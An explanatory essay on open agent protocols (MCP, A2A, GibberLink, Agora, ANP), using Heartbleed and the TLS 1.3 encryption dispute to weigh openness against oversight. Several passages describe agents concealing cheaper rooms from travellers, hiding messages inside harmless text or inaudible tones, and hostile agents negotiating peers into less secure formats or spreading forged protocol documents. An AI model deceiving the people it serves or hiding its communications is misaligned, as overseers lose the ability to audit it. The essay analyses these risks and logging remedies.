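# Open-source AI protocols and the safety tradeoffs of openness

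## What is released when an AI protocol is open

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as calling tools or sending messages. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the form and order of the messages that agents exchange with their tools or with each other. Two of the best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released for connecting agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created for agents to communicate with each other. Both are open, meaning that anyone can read the rules and build on them. But an agent system has several parts, and its makers can publish some and keep others private, so readers can infer very little from the word "open" alone about who can check the system or misuse it.

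### One booking, five layers

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to find a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights in May, for at most €150 a night. The assistant sends a message to a hotel's booking service, which is also an agent. The message has fields for the arrival date, the departure date, the number of guests and the price limit. The booking agent checks which rooms are free and replies with an offer, which the assistant accepts or turns down. This exchange depends on five things, and somebody had to decide separately whether to open each one.

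A protocol's specification is the document that defines what messages must look like and how each side must respond. For hotel bookings, it might require dates in a single format and a particular error code when the hotel is full. A protocol is open if anyone may read and implement its specification without asking permission or paying a fee.

Most developers use a software development kit (SDK) rather than working directly from that document. An SDK is ready-made code that writes and reads the messages for them. A company can publish the specification with or without its SDK. The difference between the two matters for safety because an SDK can be faulty even when the specification is sound, and every hotel that installs the SDK then has the same fault.

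Somebody also controls a protocol's future versions. If the next version of the booking protocol makes a passport number compulsory, hotels and assistants will probably have to comply. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Anthropic open-sourced MCP in November 2024 but did not hand it to the foundation, a neutral body, until December 2025. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and by June had handed it to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. Anyone could already read both protocols, but the handovers ended each company's sole authority over future versions.

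The deployed agent is the program that the hotel runs, with its instructions, memory and access to the hotel's systems. Whoever runs it is the deployer, as distinct from whoever published the protocol. Publishing the protocol does not reveal the agent's memory, its access or its instructions, which might be to offer the sea-view rooms first or to quote a higher price to business travellers.

Finally, a developer can release the weights of the AI model inside the agent, which are the numbers that training produced. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that a company keeps entirely to itself, through paid access, to models that anyone can download along with their training data and code. An open-weight model is one whose weights are available for download, even if its data and code are not. Experts still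 disagree about what else a developer must release before a model counts as open source.

One of these layers can easily be open while another is closed. One hotel might use an open protocol and an open SDK to run an agent with secret instructions on a closed model. Another might download an open-weight model and have it communicate through the hotel's own private protocol.

### What an open licence permits

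Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, change, run and redistribute its code. Code posted on a public website without such a licence is not open source. The usual test is the list of ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). A conforming licence must let people distribute modified versions, and sell or give away the software without paying a royalty. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative adds that a right to look at the code is not enough, and that recipients also get a perpetual right to "fork" it, meaning to copy it and develop it separately.

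Two of the ten criteria bear directly on misuse. Under clause 5, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, and under clause 6, it may not rule out any field of use. The stated aims are to draw contributions from as many people as possible and to stop licence terms that shut out commercial users. A licence may warn users that export control law applies, but it may not make compliance a condition. The University of California, Berkeley, once licensed an electronic design program on terms that barred the South African police from using it. That licence would fail clause 5, however good the motive. A publisher may still write such terms, but software released under them does not count as open source.

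Some developers would still like to bar harmful uses. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) includes the objection that people hold too many incompatible ethical positions. If one component forbids military use and another forbids use in meat production, anyone combining dozens of components has to meet many different conditions and may well turn to proprietary software instead. The same article also shows the drawback of having no such conditions. In an interview, a developer of an open source deepfake tool said he could not stop people from using it for things he disagreed with. Most deepfakes found online are nonconsensual pornography of women.

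A publisher keeps some control over the name. Clause 4 allows a licence to require that modified versions carry a different name or version number. The maintainers of the booking SDK could use such a requirement against a fraudster who passed off an altered copy as the original, but not to stop the fraudster from running that copy under another name.

### Two claims about openness

One claim about open protocols is that openness lets outsiders find flaws and build safety tools. Another is that it lets anyone deploy agents that other people cannot inspect. Both can be true of the same protocol, so the safety tradeoff depends on how strongly each claim holds and under what conditions.

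Part of the case for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. If the booking protocol were safe only while criminals did not know its message format, a single leak would expose every hotel, and the protocol would have to be redesigned. If its safety depends instead on each hotel's private key, a hotel that loses its key can change it.

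People sometimes draw more from Kerckhoffs's principle than it supports. Petitcolas points out elsewhere that under the principle, designers should treat the method as public while they are creating it, which does not imply that they should publish it. The principle therefore gives a reason to think that publishing a well-designed protocol does little to weaken it, but no reason to think that publishing improves it.

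The "many eyes" argument is meant to supply that reason. In *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Each user strains the program in a different way and brings different skills, so a bug that baffles its author is likely to be easy for somebody. Testers also need little coordination with one another, so a project can add more of them without much extra work. Raymond accepted a correction from Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder than understanding it.

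The same reasoning applies to safety tools, although these depend more on the specification than on the code. Anyone who knows the format of the booking messages can write a monitor that warns the traveller when a hotel's agent requests a passport number it does not need. Outsiders can also write a conformance test, an automatic check that an implementation behaves as the specification requires.

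Raymond's more careful wording, however, is conditional on "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base". A licence that permits people to look does not ensure that enough of them will.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypts connections for web servers, mail servers and much else. It implements TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. On 31 December 2011, the project added support for a TLS feature called the heartbeat, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), one side sends a short piece of data and a two-byte number giving its length, and the other side sends the same data back.

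OpenSSL's code did not check that a request's declared length matched its contents. An attacker could send a few bytes, declare a length of about 64,000 bytes, and get back the few bytes plus whatever was next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption keys. The fix was a single check that discards any request whose declared length exceeds its contents.

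The flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the specification it implemented. Durumeric and colleagues tested servers by sending malformed heartbeat requests, which an implementation that follows the specification should reject. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered them, while other popular libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, discarded them or did not support heartbeats.

OpenSSL released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014. For just over two years, anyone could have seen the mistake in the code of a library that secured a large part of the web. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

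A reviewer approved the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug into OpenSSL. Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies then used the software for free and "no one took the time to review the code after its release". Robin Seggelmann, the developer who had introduced the bug, also complained in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) that too few people scrutinised the library. Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that handled the project's finances, told LinuxInsider that most of OpenSSL's developers were part-time volunteers and that the project had received less than $2,000 in donations the previous year. According to OpenSSL (2023), it was only after Heartbleed that the Linux Foundation raised money from companies to pay for two full-time developers for three years and a security audit.

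Heartbleed is consistent with the claim that outsiders find flaws. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently less than two weeks later. But Heartbleed also shows that access to code does not ensure that anyone reads it, even when the code is famous and the stakes are high. A young agent protocol with a few hundred users is less likely to attract careful readers than OpenSSL was.

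AI may be changing this, since software can now do much of the reading. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes an account by the security company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve previously unknown flaws that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. One of them, described in the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* by Mraz (2026), came from a common mistake in which the code failed to validate values in a file before using them. Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and audits by skilled teams had missed them for more than two decades. OpenSSL accepted the AI system's proposed patches for five of the flaws.

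These results strengthen the "many eyes" argument for the future but weaken it as an account of the past. Attackers can also point similar systems at the same public code, and people quickly developed working exploits online for the most serious of the twelve flaws. Schneier expects both attackers and defenders to use the capability, and openness does not determine which of them gets to a given flaw first.

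### Hidden messages and hidden agents

The claim that openness lets anyone deploy uninspectable agents is based on the terms of open-source licences. If the booking SDK is open source, its publisher cannot restrict it to honest hotels. Many open licences also allow people to build the code into closed products. Others, called "copyleft" licences, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. But the Open Source Initiative notes that most of these apply only when someone distributes a copy. A hotel that runs a modified agent on its own server and lets others send it messages has not distributed the software, so it usually does not have to share its code. The Affero GPL is an exception, because it also covers modified software that people use over a network.

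"Uninspectable" covers two problems, though. An opaque message is one that an observer cannot read without a decoder, a key or a description of its format. If the assistant and the booking agent agreed to replace their sentences with a string such as "LX-2-0514-150", a traveller reading the log would not know what the assistant had requested unless someone published a table of the codes. Opacity also depends on the observer, since encryption hides a message from the network but leaves it readable at both ends.

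An opaque agent's model, instructions, memory and tools are hidden from the other party, though its messages may be readable. The booking agent might write "Our cheapest room is €145" while following a private instruction to conceal the €110 rooms from any assistant that states a limit of €150. Every message is readable and conforms to the specification, so detecting the deception would take access to the hotel's records or repeated test requests with different price limits.

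An open specification helps the traveller who can't read the log a lot, but it does little for the one the hotel overcharged. Openness isn't to blame for all of the concealment, because hotels could run deceptive booking software long before anyone published an agent protocol.

### Marginal risk

To separate the harm that a release causes from harm that would have happened anyway, researchers use the idea of marginal risk:

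marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it, given what is already available. In the booking case, the harm from a hotel that would have cheated guests through a private system anyway is in both terms, so it cancels out. Marginal risk rises if a swindler could afford to set up a fake hotel only because the SDK was free, and falls if an outsider finds a flaw in time to prevent a theft. The result can be negative, which means the release has made people safer.

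Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk for AI models as the risk a release adds to what already exists, and their warning about it also applies to protocols. Each release raises the baseline risk against which the next is compared, so a series of releases can each add an acceptably small amount of risk and together add a great deal. Marginal risk is also hard to estimate because it compares the world with the release to the world without it, and only one of them happens.

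### Five questions for any release

Five questions help show which layers were open in a given case and who bore the consequences. The answers below are for OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed.

1. What did the publisher open? The project opened the library's source code. The specification for the heartbeat feature was also public, as a document that appeared in February 2012.

2. Who could inspect it? Anyone with the skill, from the day the code went in. It is worth asking separately who did.

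3. Who could deploy it? Anyone, without telling the project. Durumeric and colleagues found the flaw in more than 70 models of embedded devices and software packages, on top of the web servers.

4. Who could fix or withdraw it? The project could publish a corrected version, and did so on the day of disclosure. OpenSSL (2014) also told users who could not upgrade that they could rebuild the library with the heartbeat switched off, a remedy that depended on their having the source code. But the project could not recall old copies, and each deployer had to act. The 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours, while 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. When the researchers contacted the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, patching rose by 47%.

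5. What stayed hidden? For a while, the existence of the flaw. Google patched its own servers on 21 March and told OpenSSL's core team on 1 April. A few large firms learned of the problem before the public did, while Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu did not. Whether anyone had exploited it earlier is also uncertain. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the disclosure in traffic records from four sites, but those records could not show what had happened elsewhere.

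## GibberLink and Agora: agent messages that people cannot read unaided

GibberLink is an open source program that lets two AI voice agents switch from spoken English to tones once they recognize that they are both AIs. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, software engineers at Meta according to heise online's *When AI talks to AI*, wrote it during a weekend hackathon in London in February 2025. Their video showed two agents arranging a hotel booking, first in English and then in tones that sounded like a dial-up modem. The video spread widely, and some viewers feared that AI systems had begun using their own language.

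People cannot understand GibberLink's tones unaided, but a free decoder turns them back into English. Messages in Agora, a protocol that a mostly Oxford-based team published in 2024, are harder to read because its agents write new message formats as they go, and a reader needs the right description for each format.

### How the switch worked

ElevenLabs, which co-organised the hackathon, sells software for building voice agents. According to its article *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the developers prompted one agent to get a hotel room for a wedding and the other to act as the hotel's booking system, without telling either that the other was an AI. They also gave both agents a tool (code that the model can trigger) and an instruction on when to use it. *Gibberlink*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the instruction, which tells an agent to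 call the tool only once it realises that the "user is an AI agent AND they confirmed to switch", so it would keep speaking to a human.

In the video, the caller introduces itself as an AI agent acting for a customer. The hotel's agent replies that it is an AI too and proposes the switch. The tool call then ends the ElevenLabs speech call and starts ggwave, an open source library by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound. The language models continue the same conversation in ordinary text, but tones now carry that text directly, whereas before the switch software converted it to a synthetic voice and back. Both devices also show the messages on their screens.

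### From bytes to tones

A computer stores an English letter as one byte, which is eight bits. The documentation for ggwave describes how the library splits each byte into two chunks of four bits, so that every chunk has one of 16 possible values. It then plays six tones at once, one for each chunk, and so sends three bytes at a time. Each of the six positions has its own band of 16 frequencies, which keeps the tones apart. In the audible mode, the frequency in hertz is

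frequency = 1875 + 46.875 × (16 × position + value)

where the position runs from 0 to 5 and the value from 0 to 15. The letter M, for example, is the byte 01001101. Its chunks are 0100 and 1101, or 4 and 13. If they take positions 0 and 1, ggwave plays one tone at 2,062.5 Hz and another at about 3,234 Hz.

The library also adds extra bytes, calculated from the message by Reed–Solomon coding, so that the receiver can repair a limited number of errors caused by noise. Special sounds mark the beginning and end of each transmission. The receiver records the sound between them, identifies the frequencies, looks up the chunks they represent and repairs any errors it can.

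A second mode starts at 15,000 Hz, which many adults cannot hear. Agents using it could exchange messages without a bystander noticing.

### Speed and computing cost

Luke Harries of ElevenLabs described the protocol as "80% more efficient" without giving a measurement or a baseline. "Efficient" could mean that calls are shorter or that they are cheaper, and the evidence for each is different.

ggwave's documented rate is 8 to 16 bytes per second. At that rate, the 60-byte message "Room in Lisbon, 14 to 16 May, two guests, 150 euros a night." takes 3.75 to 7.5 seconds to send as tones, not counting the markers. Read aloud, it is 16 words and takes about 6.4 seconds at 150 words a minute. The tones therefore save less than three seconds at the fastest setting and take longer than speech at the slowest.

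Structured data does not help much either. ElevenLabs calls the exchanges "blisteringly fast" on its showcase page, *Gibberlink*. The page's sample message, which has labelled fields for the number of guests and the arrival date, is 36 bytes long and would take 2.25 to 4.5 seconds to send. A person could say "two guests from the twelfth of April" in about three seconds. The coded booking request from the earlier example, "LX-2-0514-150", is 13 bytes and would take 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. On a channel this slow, most of the possible time saving comes from abbreviation, which also makes the decoded message harder to read.

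The case for lower computing costs is stronger. Starkov justified the project by saying that generating human-like speech for a machine would be "a waste of compute, money, time, and environment". Simple signal processing replaces speech synthesis at one end and speech recognition at the other, but the language models still read and write every message, so that cost stays the same. If Harries meant that computing costs fall by 80%, speech processing would have to account for at least four-fifths of the computing cost of a call. *GibberLink* (Yadav, 2025), an article in the trade publication eWEEK, repeats the promise of savings in computing, energy and delay, also without figures. The saving is probably real, but its size is unknown.

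Sound is also a strange choice for agents that have an internet connection. One contributor to the forum thread pointed out that models can write more than 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, far more than ggwave can carry. Others suggested the agents exchange a web address and continue over a direct data link. GibberLink's advantage is that it works through ordinary speakers and microphones, with no prior arrangement between the two companies' systems.

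### The alarm and the reply

heise online reported that people wondered whether such systems would shut them out of conversations, and that sceptics feared a loss of control. In the forum thread, one user objected that the tones gave "uninspectable AI systems" a way to hide harmful information. Another replied that the video displayed the text live. The objector was not reassured, and answered that future systems might alter the encoding to carry something extra. Similar fears returned when agents on the social network Moltbook posted about private languages.

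Starkov answered some of this in a Q&A on LinkedIn. Asked whether the agents had come up with the protocol on their own, he replied "Nope!" He and Pidkuiko had chosen ggwave because it was the most convenient library they could find in the time they had, and modems had used similar methods since the 1980s. The code is public under the MIT licence, which has few conditions, and ElevenLabs engineers audited it. Gerganov offers a free web app, Waver, that decodes ggwave tones, so anyone can play the video near a computer running it and read the whole conversation.

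The agents therefore did not invent a secret language. The objector's later point still stands, that an agent might smuggle extra information into a message, but an agent doesn't need tones to do that. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) discusses research by Motwani and colleagues in which agents hid messages inside harmless-looking text, although the models of the time could not do so reliably. Hidden content of that kind is arguably the greater worry, because audible tones at least alert the listener that there is something to decode.

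### Encoding is not encryption

Encoding changes the form of a message by a rule, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Encryption also requires a key. The decoding function in the ggwave Python package takes a recording and returns the text without a key, so GibberLink has no secrecy by Kerckhoffs's standard, which assumes that an opponent knows the method. This helps oversight but harms the traveller's privacy, since anyone within earshot could record the booking and decode it.

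A deployer could easily change this. ggwave carries whatever bytes it receives, so the hotel could encrypt the text before passing it to the library. Waver would still recover the bytes, but they would look random to anyone without the key. Encryption would make the call slightly longer. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, typically adds 28 bytes, so the 60-byte message would grow to 88 bytes and take between 5.5 and 11 seconds to send as tones.

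Wibowo and Polyzos note that even when messages are encrypted, an observer can infer intent or business logic from their frequency, volume and timing. How much more outsiders should be able to read is a question that network operators and privacy engineers have already argued over for encrypted internet traffic.

Because the code is open, the public has a decoder for the original, but the MIT licence also lets anyone make closed versions that the decoder cannot read.

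### Agora: formats that agents write for themselves

People designed GibberLink's format before any agent used it. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, which lets agents design formats themselves. Agora is a "meta protocol", a set of rules by which agents agree on other protocols. Natural language lets agents discuss anything, but it can be ambiguous, and having a language model process every message is expensive. A fixed format is cheap and precise, but somebody has to design it and write software for each task. Agents on Agora therefore use established formats or their own for frequent exchanges and natural language for rare ones.

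The central object is the protocol document, a plain-text description of a message format that contains everything an agent needs in order to use it. Marro and colleagues show how two agents produce one. "Alice" manages bookings for a London tour company and runs on Meta's Llama 3 405B model. "Bob" provides weather forecasts and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They begin in English. As the cost of repeated questions mounts, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable format, finds none and opens a negotiation. She proposes that each request contain a date and a location. Bob fills in the details:

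- the date has the form year-month-day
- the temperature is in degrees Celsius
- precipitation is in millimetres
- the weather is "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy"

Alice accepts and writes out the final document. Each agent then writes a routine, a short program that handles that agent's side of the exchange. After that, the routines handle the messages, and neither model has to read them.

Agora identifies each of these documents by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text with the standard function SHA-1, so no central authority has to name them. Changing a single comma produces a different hash. A message between agents has three fields: the hash of the document, a list of places to download it, and the body of the request. A receiver that lacks the document can download it, check that its hash matches and keep a copy. If the receiver cannot use the format, it replies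 with the status "rejected".

An empty hash field means the body is in natural language. Agents use natural language when a routine fails, when a request is a one-off, or when they have never dealt with each other.

### What the savings were

Negotiating the weather format and writing the routines cost $0.043 in model fees, while one exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average. The format therefore pays for itself on the third use, since three such exchanges would have cost $0.060.

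Marro and colleagues then simulated a network of 100 agents running on three different models. Eighty-five were assistants with tasks to complete, and 15 provided services such as hotel bookings, taxis and food orders. An assistant looked for an existing format after three exchanges of the same type with a service, and negotiated a new one after five. Three databases stored the finished format documents and passed them on to one another, so agents could use formats written by agents they had never dealt with.

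Over 1,000 requests, the Agora network cost $7.67 to run, compared with $36.23 for a network that used only natural language. Negotiation made up 6% of Agora's cost, checking whether existing formats were suitable 22%, writing routines 17%, and natural language 54%. The network used language models less as its stock of documents grew, so a longer run would have shown a larger saving.

These are 2024 prices for 2024 models, and the test conditions were easy. The taxi agent didn't send real taxis, each task needed a single round of communication, and the researchers told the agents whom to contact. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, also point out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no explicit model of an attacker. The simulation is good evidence that negotiated formats can save money, but not that they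 are safe between agents that don't know each other.

How easily a person can read an Agora message depends on its format. In the demonstration, Alice's request is easy to read because it has a field marked "location" containing "London, UK" and another marked "date". Bob's reply is slightly harder, since only the document specifies that a precipitation of 12 means 12 millimetres. Agora would also permit a format in which the whole request was "7Q".

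Agents have less reason to abbreviate messages in Agora than over GibberLink's slow audio channel. Most of Agora's savings come from taking the language model out of routine exchanges, and shortening a message sent over the internet saves almost nothing. Cost alone therefore probably won't lead agents to use cryptic formats, though a deployer could still ask for one.

### The Agent Network Protocol

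The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open source project for connecting agents from different organisations, has a similar negotiation layer. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites the Agora paper in describing this layer, and *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) names Agora as an example of what such a layer could use. Negotiation is optional in ANP (*How Far Does the Poison Travel?*, 2026), so two ANP agents may instead use a format that people have already published.

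Under ANP, one agent describes in natural language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and proposes one or more formats. The other accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal, and they continue until they agree or give up. If they agree, each generates and installs code for the chosen format. Before live use, they agree on test data and debug the code together, a step that Agora's specification lacks. Such a test might reveal that the assistant's code treats €150 as the limit for one night while the hotel's code treats it as the limit for the whole stay.

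ANP also handles identity more strictly. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, an address linked to a public key, so others can verify its signature without a central authority. The same keys support end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company relaying messages between two agents from reading them. For high-risk actions such as transferring money, the white paper calls for explicit human approval.

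ANP's agents, like Agora's, can save the formats they negotiate and share them with others. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to give agents an incentive to do so. This matters because outsiders cannot look up a format that two agents keep to themselves.

ANP has gone further towards adoption than Agora. The 2025 survey listed Agora as "Drafting" and ANP as "Landing". *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework based on ANP. Its authors, who came from the ANP community, Huawei and China's three large telecoms operators, submitted it in October 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and was due to expire in April 2026.

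### Risks in the negotiation

Anbiaee and colleagues compared Agora and ANP with MCP and A2A on 12 types of weakness. They scored the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3, multiplied the two, and counted a result of 6 or 9 as high risk. They worked from specifications and design choices because the protocols were too new to have much of a track record. The scores are therefore expert judgements about what could go wrong, and provide little evidence of how often it does.

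Agora was rated high risk both in operation and when formats change. The main concern is that agents pass protocol documents to one another, so a forged, altered or outdated document could spread through a network and corrupt many agents' work. Agents also declare their own identities, and negotiating in natural language can leak information about what they are doing. ANP scored better, largely because its identity checks are stronger, but it still had gaps in how it verifies the software that agents depend on.

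An Agora receiver checks each downloaded document against its hash, which should expose a tampered copy of a known document. But the hash does not identify the author or show that the format is safe. A harmful new document and an old one with a known flaw both have valid hashes.

Wibowo and Polyzos describe a related danger, in which a hostile agent pretends to have a compatibility problem and persuades another to accept a less secure format, such as free text instead of structured data. Free text is the easiest format for people to read, but it also gives a hostile agent much more room to insert misleading instructions than a field that accepts only a date. Wibowo and Polyzos suggest that agents need a minimum level of security that they cannot negotiate away, but found little work on how to enforce one.

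For the two projects that this debate began with, the five questions have these answers:

| | GibberLink | Agora |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The code | The specification and the code for the demonstrations |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone, and ElevenLabs engineers did | Anyone for the specification, but only holders of a protocol document can fully interpret messages that use it |
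| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | Anyone, without a central authority |
| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The developers could correct their own version but not other people's copies | An agent can reject a document, but nobody can recall the copies that others hold |
| What stayed hidden? | The text, from listeners without a decoder | Any format that agents do not share, and the routines behind it |

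### What a reviewer must have kept

Suppose the traveller discovers in May that the assistant booked the wrong nights, and asks someone to check the records. If the agents used GibberLink, that person would need only a recording of the call and a copy of ggwave to decode the messages. If they used Agora, the log might contain only hashes and short strings of data.

The protocol document is the most important record to keep, because nobody can recover its text from the hash and the download addresses in the message may no longer work. The hash is useful only for checking that a surviving copy is the right one, and even that check can be fooled. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest deployer could in principle prepare two documents that share a hash, use one and show the reviewer the other. A newer hash function would prevent this.

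The reviewer would also need the routines each agent wrote, because code can be faulty even when the specification is sound, as Heartbleed showed. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) notes that these routines handle repeated requests without further use of the language model. The model's own logs may therefore contain no trace of the exchange that went wrong. The transcript of the negotiation would also help, because it might show that the two agents understood a field differently from the start.

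ANP's encryption scheme uses temporary keys for each session, which agents normally discard afterwards. Someone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could not decrypt it months later, even with the agents' permanent keys. The messages could be read then only if at least one side had saved the readable text at the time. Chang and colleagues recommend complete logs of sensitive signing operations. Those logs could prove that the traveller approved a payment, but they would not necessarily show what the agents had told each other beforehand.

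Finally, the records may be in several places. In one of Marro and colleagues' examples, an assistant orders food from a restaurant's agent, which contacts a delivery agent, which gets traffic information from a fourth agent. No agent has information about what happens beyond the agents it deals with directly. Wibowo and Polyzos favour shared logging standards for high-stakes exchanges. Like aircraft flight recorders, the logs would capture the sequence of decisions, without exposing each company's private software. Agora leaves the storage of protocol documents to the agents, so a reviewer would depend on what each deployer had chosen to keep.

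## Two earlier disputes: encryption in TLS 1.3 and Gab's use of Mastodon

Internet engineers argued about who may read messages sent over an open protocol, and who may use open software, well before AI agents raised the same problems. Between 2016 and 2018, US banks asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to let them keep reading encrypted traffic on their own networks. In 2019, the social network Gab adopted the code of Mastodon, an open source program for running social networks, and Mastodon's developers could not stop it.

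### How companies read traffic under older TLS

TLS encrypts each connection with a session key, which the two sides agree on in an opening exchange called the handshake. Older versions allowed RSA key exchange, in which the browser chose a random secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. The server decrypted the secret with its private key, and both sides calculated the session key from it.

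Because the server used the same private key for every such connection, a company could copy the key to a monitoring device on its network. The device recorded passing traffic, decrypted the secret in each handshake and worked out the session key, without interfering with the connection. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Polk and colleagues, 2024) reports that most corporate monitoring tools relied on this weakness and could decrypt past, present and future traffic.

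A thief with the key could do the same. Heartbleed could leak a server's private key, so anyone who had recorded that server's RSA traffic beforehand could then go back and read it. TLS 1.3, which Rescorla (2018), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, set out as RFC 8446, was designed to provide forward secrecy: stealing a server's long-term key does not expose its earlier conversations. (An RFC, or Request for Comments, is a document in the series where the IETF publishes its standards.)

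In place of RSA key exchange, TLS 1.3 normally uses the Diffie–Hellman method. Both sides know a prime number p and a second number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

shared secret = (g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p

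With p = 23 and g = 5, a client that picks the secret number 6 sends 8, the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23. A server that picks 15 sends 19. The client then computes 19^6 and the server computes 8^15, and both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but not the secret numbers. Recovering those is easy at this size but infeasible with the numbers that TLS uses. If both sides pick new secret numbers for each connection and delete them afterwards, nobody can reconstruct the session key later. The server's long-term key is used only to sign the handshake, which proves that the server is genuine.

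### The banks' request

The IETF's TLS working group dropped RSA key exchange from its draft in mid-2014, according to the security company Rapid7 (2016). Banks objected in September 2016, when the group was on its fifteenth draft. Andrew Kennedy wrote to its mailing list on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies.

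Banks decrypted their internal traffic to catch intruders, malware and fraud, and to trace faults through several layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep the messages of certain employees, such as brokers, in a form that investigators could read. Kennedy (2016) added in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that a bank could fire an employee who bypassed the controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

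The letter also explained why the banks did not want the obvious alternatives:

- Monitoring software at the endpoints, the computers at either end of a connection, would have to work on every machine at all times. An employee under supervision could also tamper with it.
- Exporting the key for each session would be unwieldy on busy servers, where nobody knows in advance which session will matter.
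- Decrypting and re-encrypting traffic at a device in the middle would add delay and more points of failure.

Kennedy asked the group to hold back the standard until it had adopted a workable solution. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered "no", explaining that "We're trying to build a more secure internet", and pointed out that RSA key exchange had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier. The next day BITS denied that it was asking for RSA back. Eric Rescorla (2016), the editor of TLS 1.3, suggested in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that BITS describe its requirements without reference to any particular protocol.

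Another cryptographer, Hugo Krawczyk, had already suggested a workaround in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016). A server could use the same secret number for every connection, giving up forward secrecy. In the example above, a monitoring device that knew the server's secret number, 15, could take the client's 8 from a recording and calculate the shared secret. Krawczyk said this would need careful analysis, and wondered whether he should be putting "surveillance-friendly ideas in people's minds" at all.

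BITS later proposed a TLS 1.3 extension called "Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter", which the security company Venafi describes. If the client agreed, the server would include the session's secrets in the handshake, encrypted so that only an authorised monitor could read them. Asking for consent was an advantage, but nothing in the design would have limited the extension to data centres, and a government or internet provider could have blocked any client that refused.

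The IETF decided at its London meeting in March 2018 to keep third parties out of TLS 1.3 connections, as IP-Watch (2018) reported. BITS responded that the result would be "privacy for crooks".

### The IETF's reasons

The IETF had faced a similar question in 1999, when engineers working on internet telephony asked whether to build in wiretapping, which the law often required of telephone companies. In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards. Laws differ from country to country, so an international body is the wrong place to implement any one country's laws. A wiretapping function also makes a protocol more complex, which almost always makes it less secure, and somebody then has to protect access to the function. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and no protocol can detect whether the person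 using it has a good reason.

RFC 2804 does not clearly cover the banks, though. It defines wiretapping as delivering information to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or any recipient. A bank that decrypts traffic to its own servers is the recipient and knows about the decryption.

The second document, RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), is broader. It records the IETF's consensus, after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies, that its protocols should make large-scale, indiscriminate surveillance much more expensive or infeasible. The motive does not matter, because benevolent monitors and criminals use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot block one while allowing the other. But Farrell and Tschofenig also accept that some monitoring is beneficial and that making networks unmanageable would be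 unacceptable, a passage the banks could fairly have cited in their favour.

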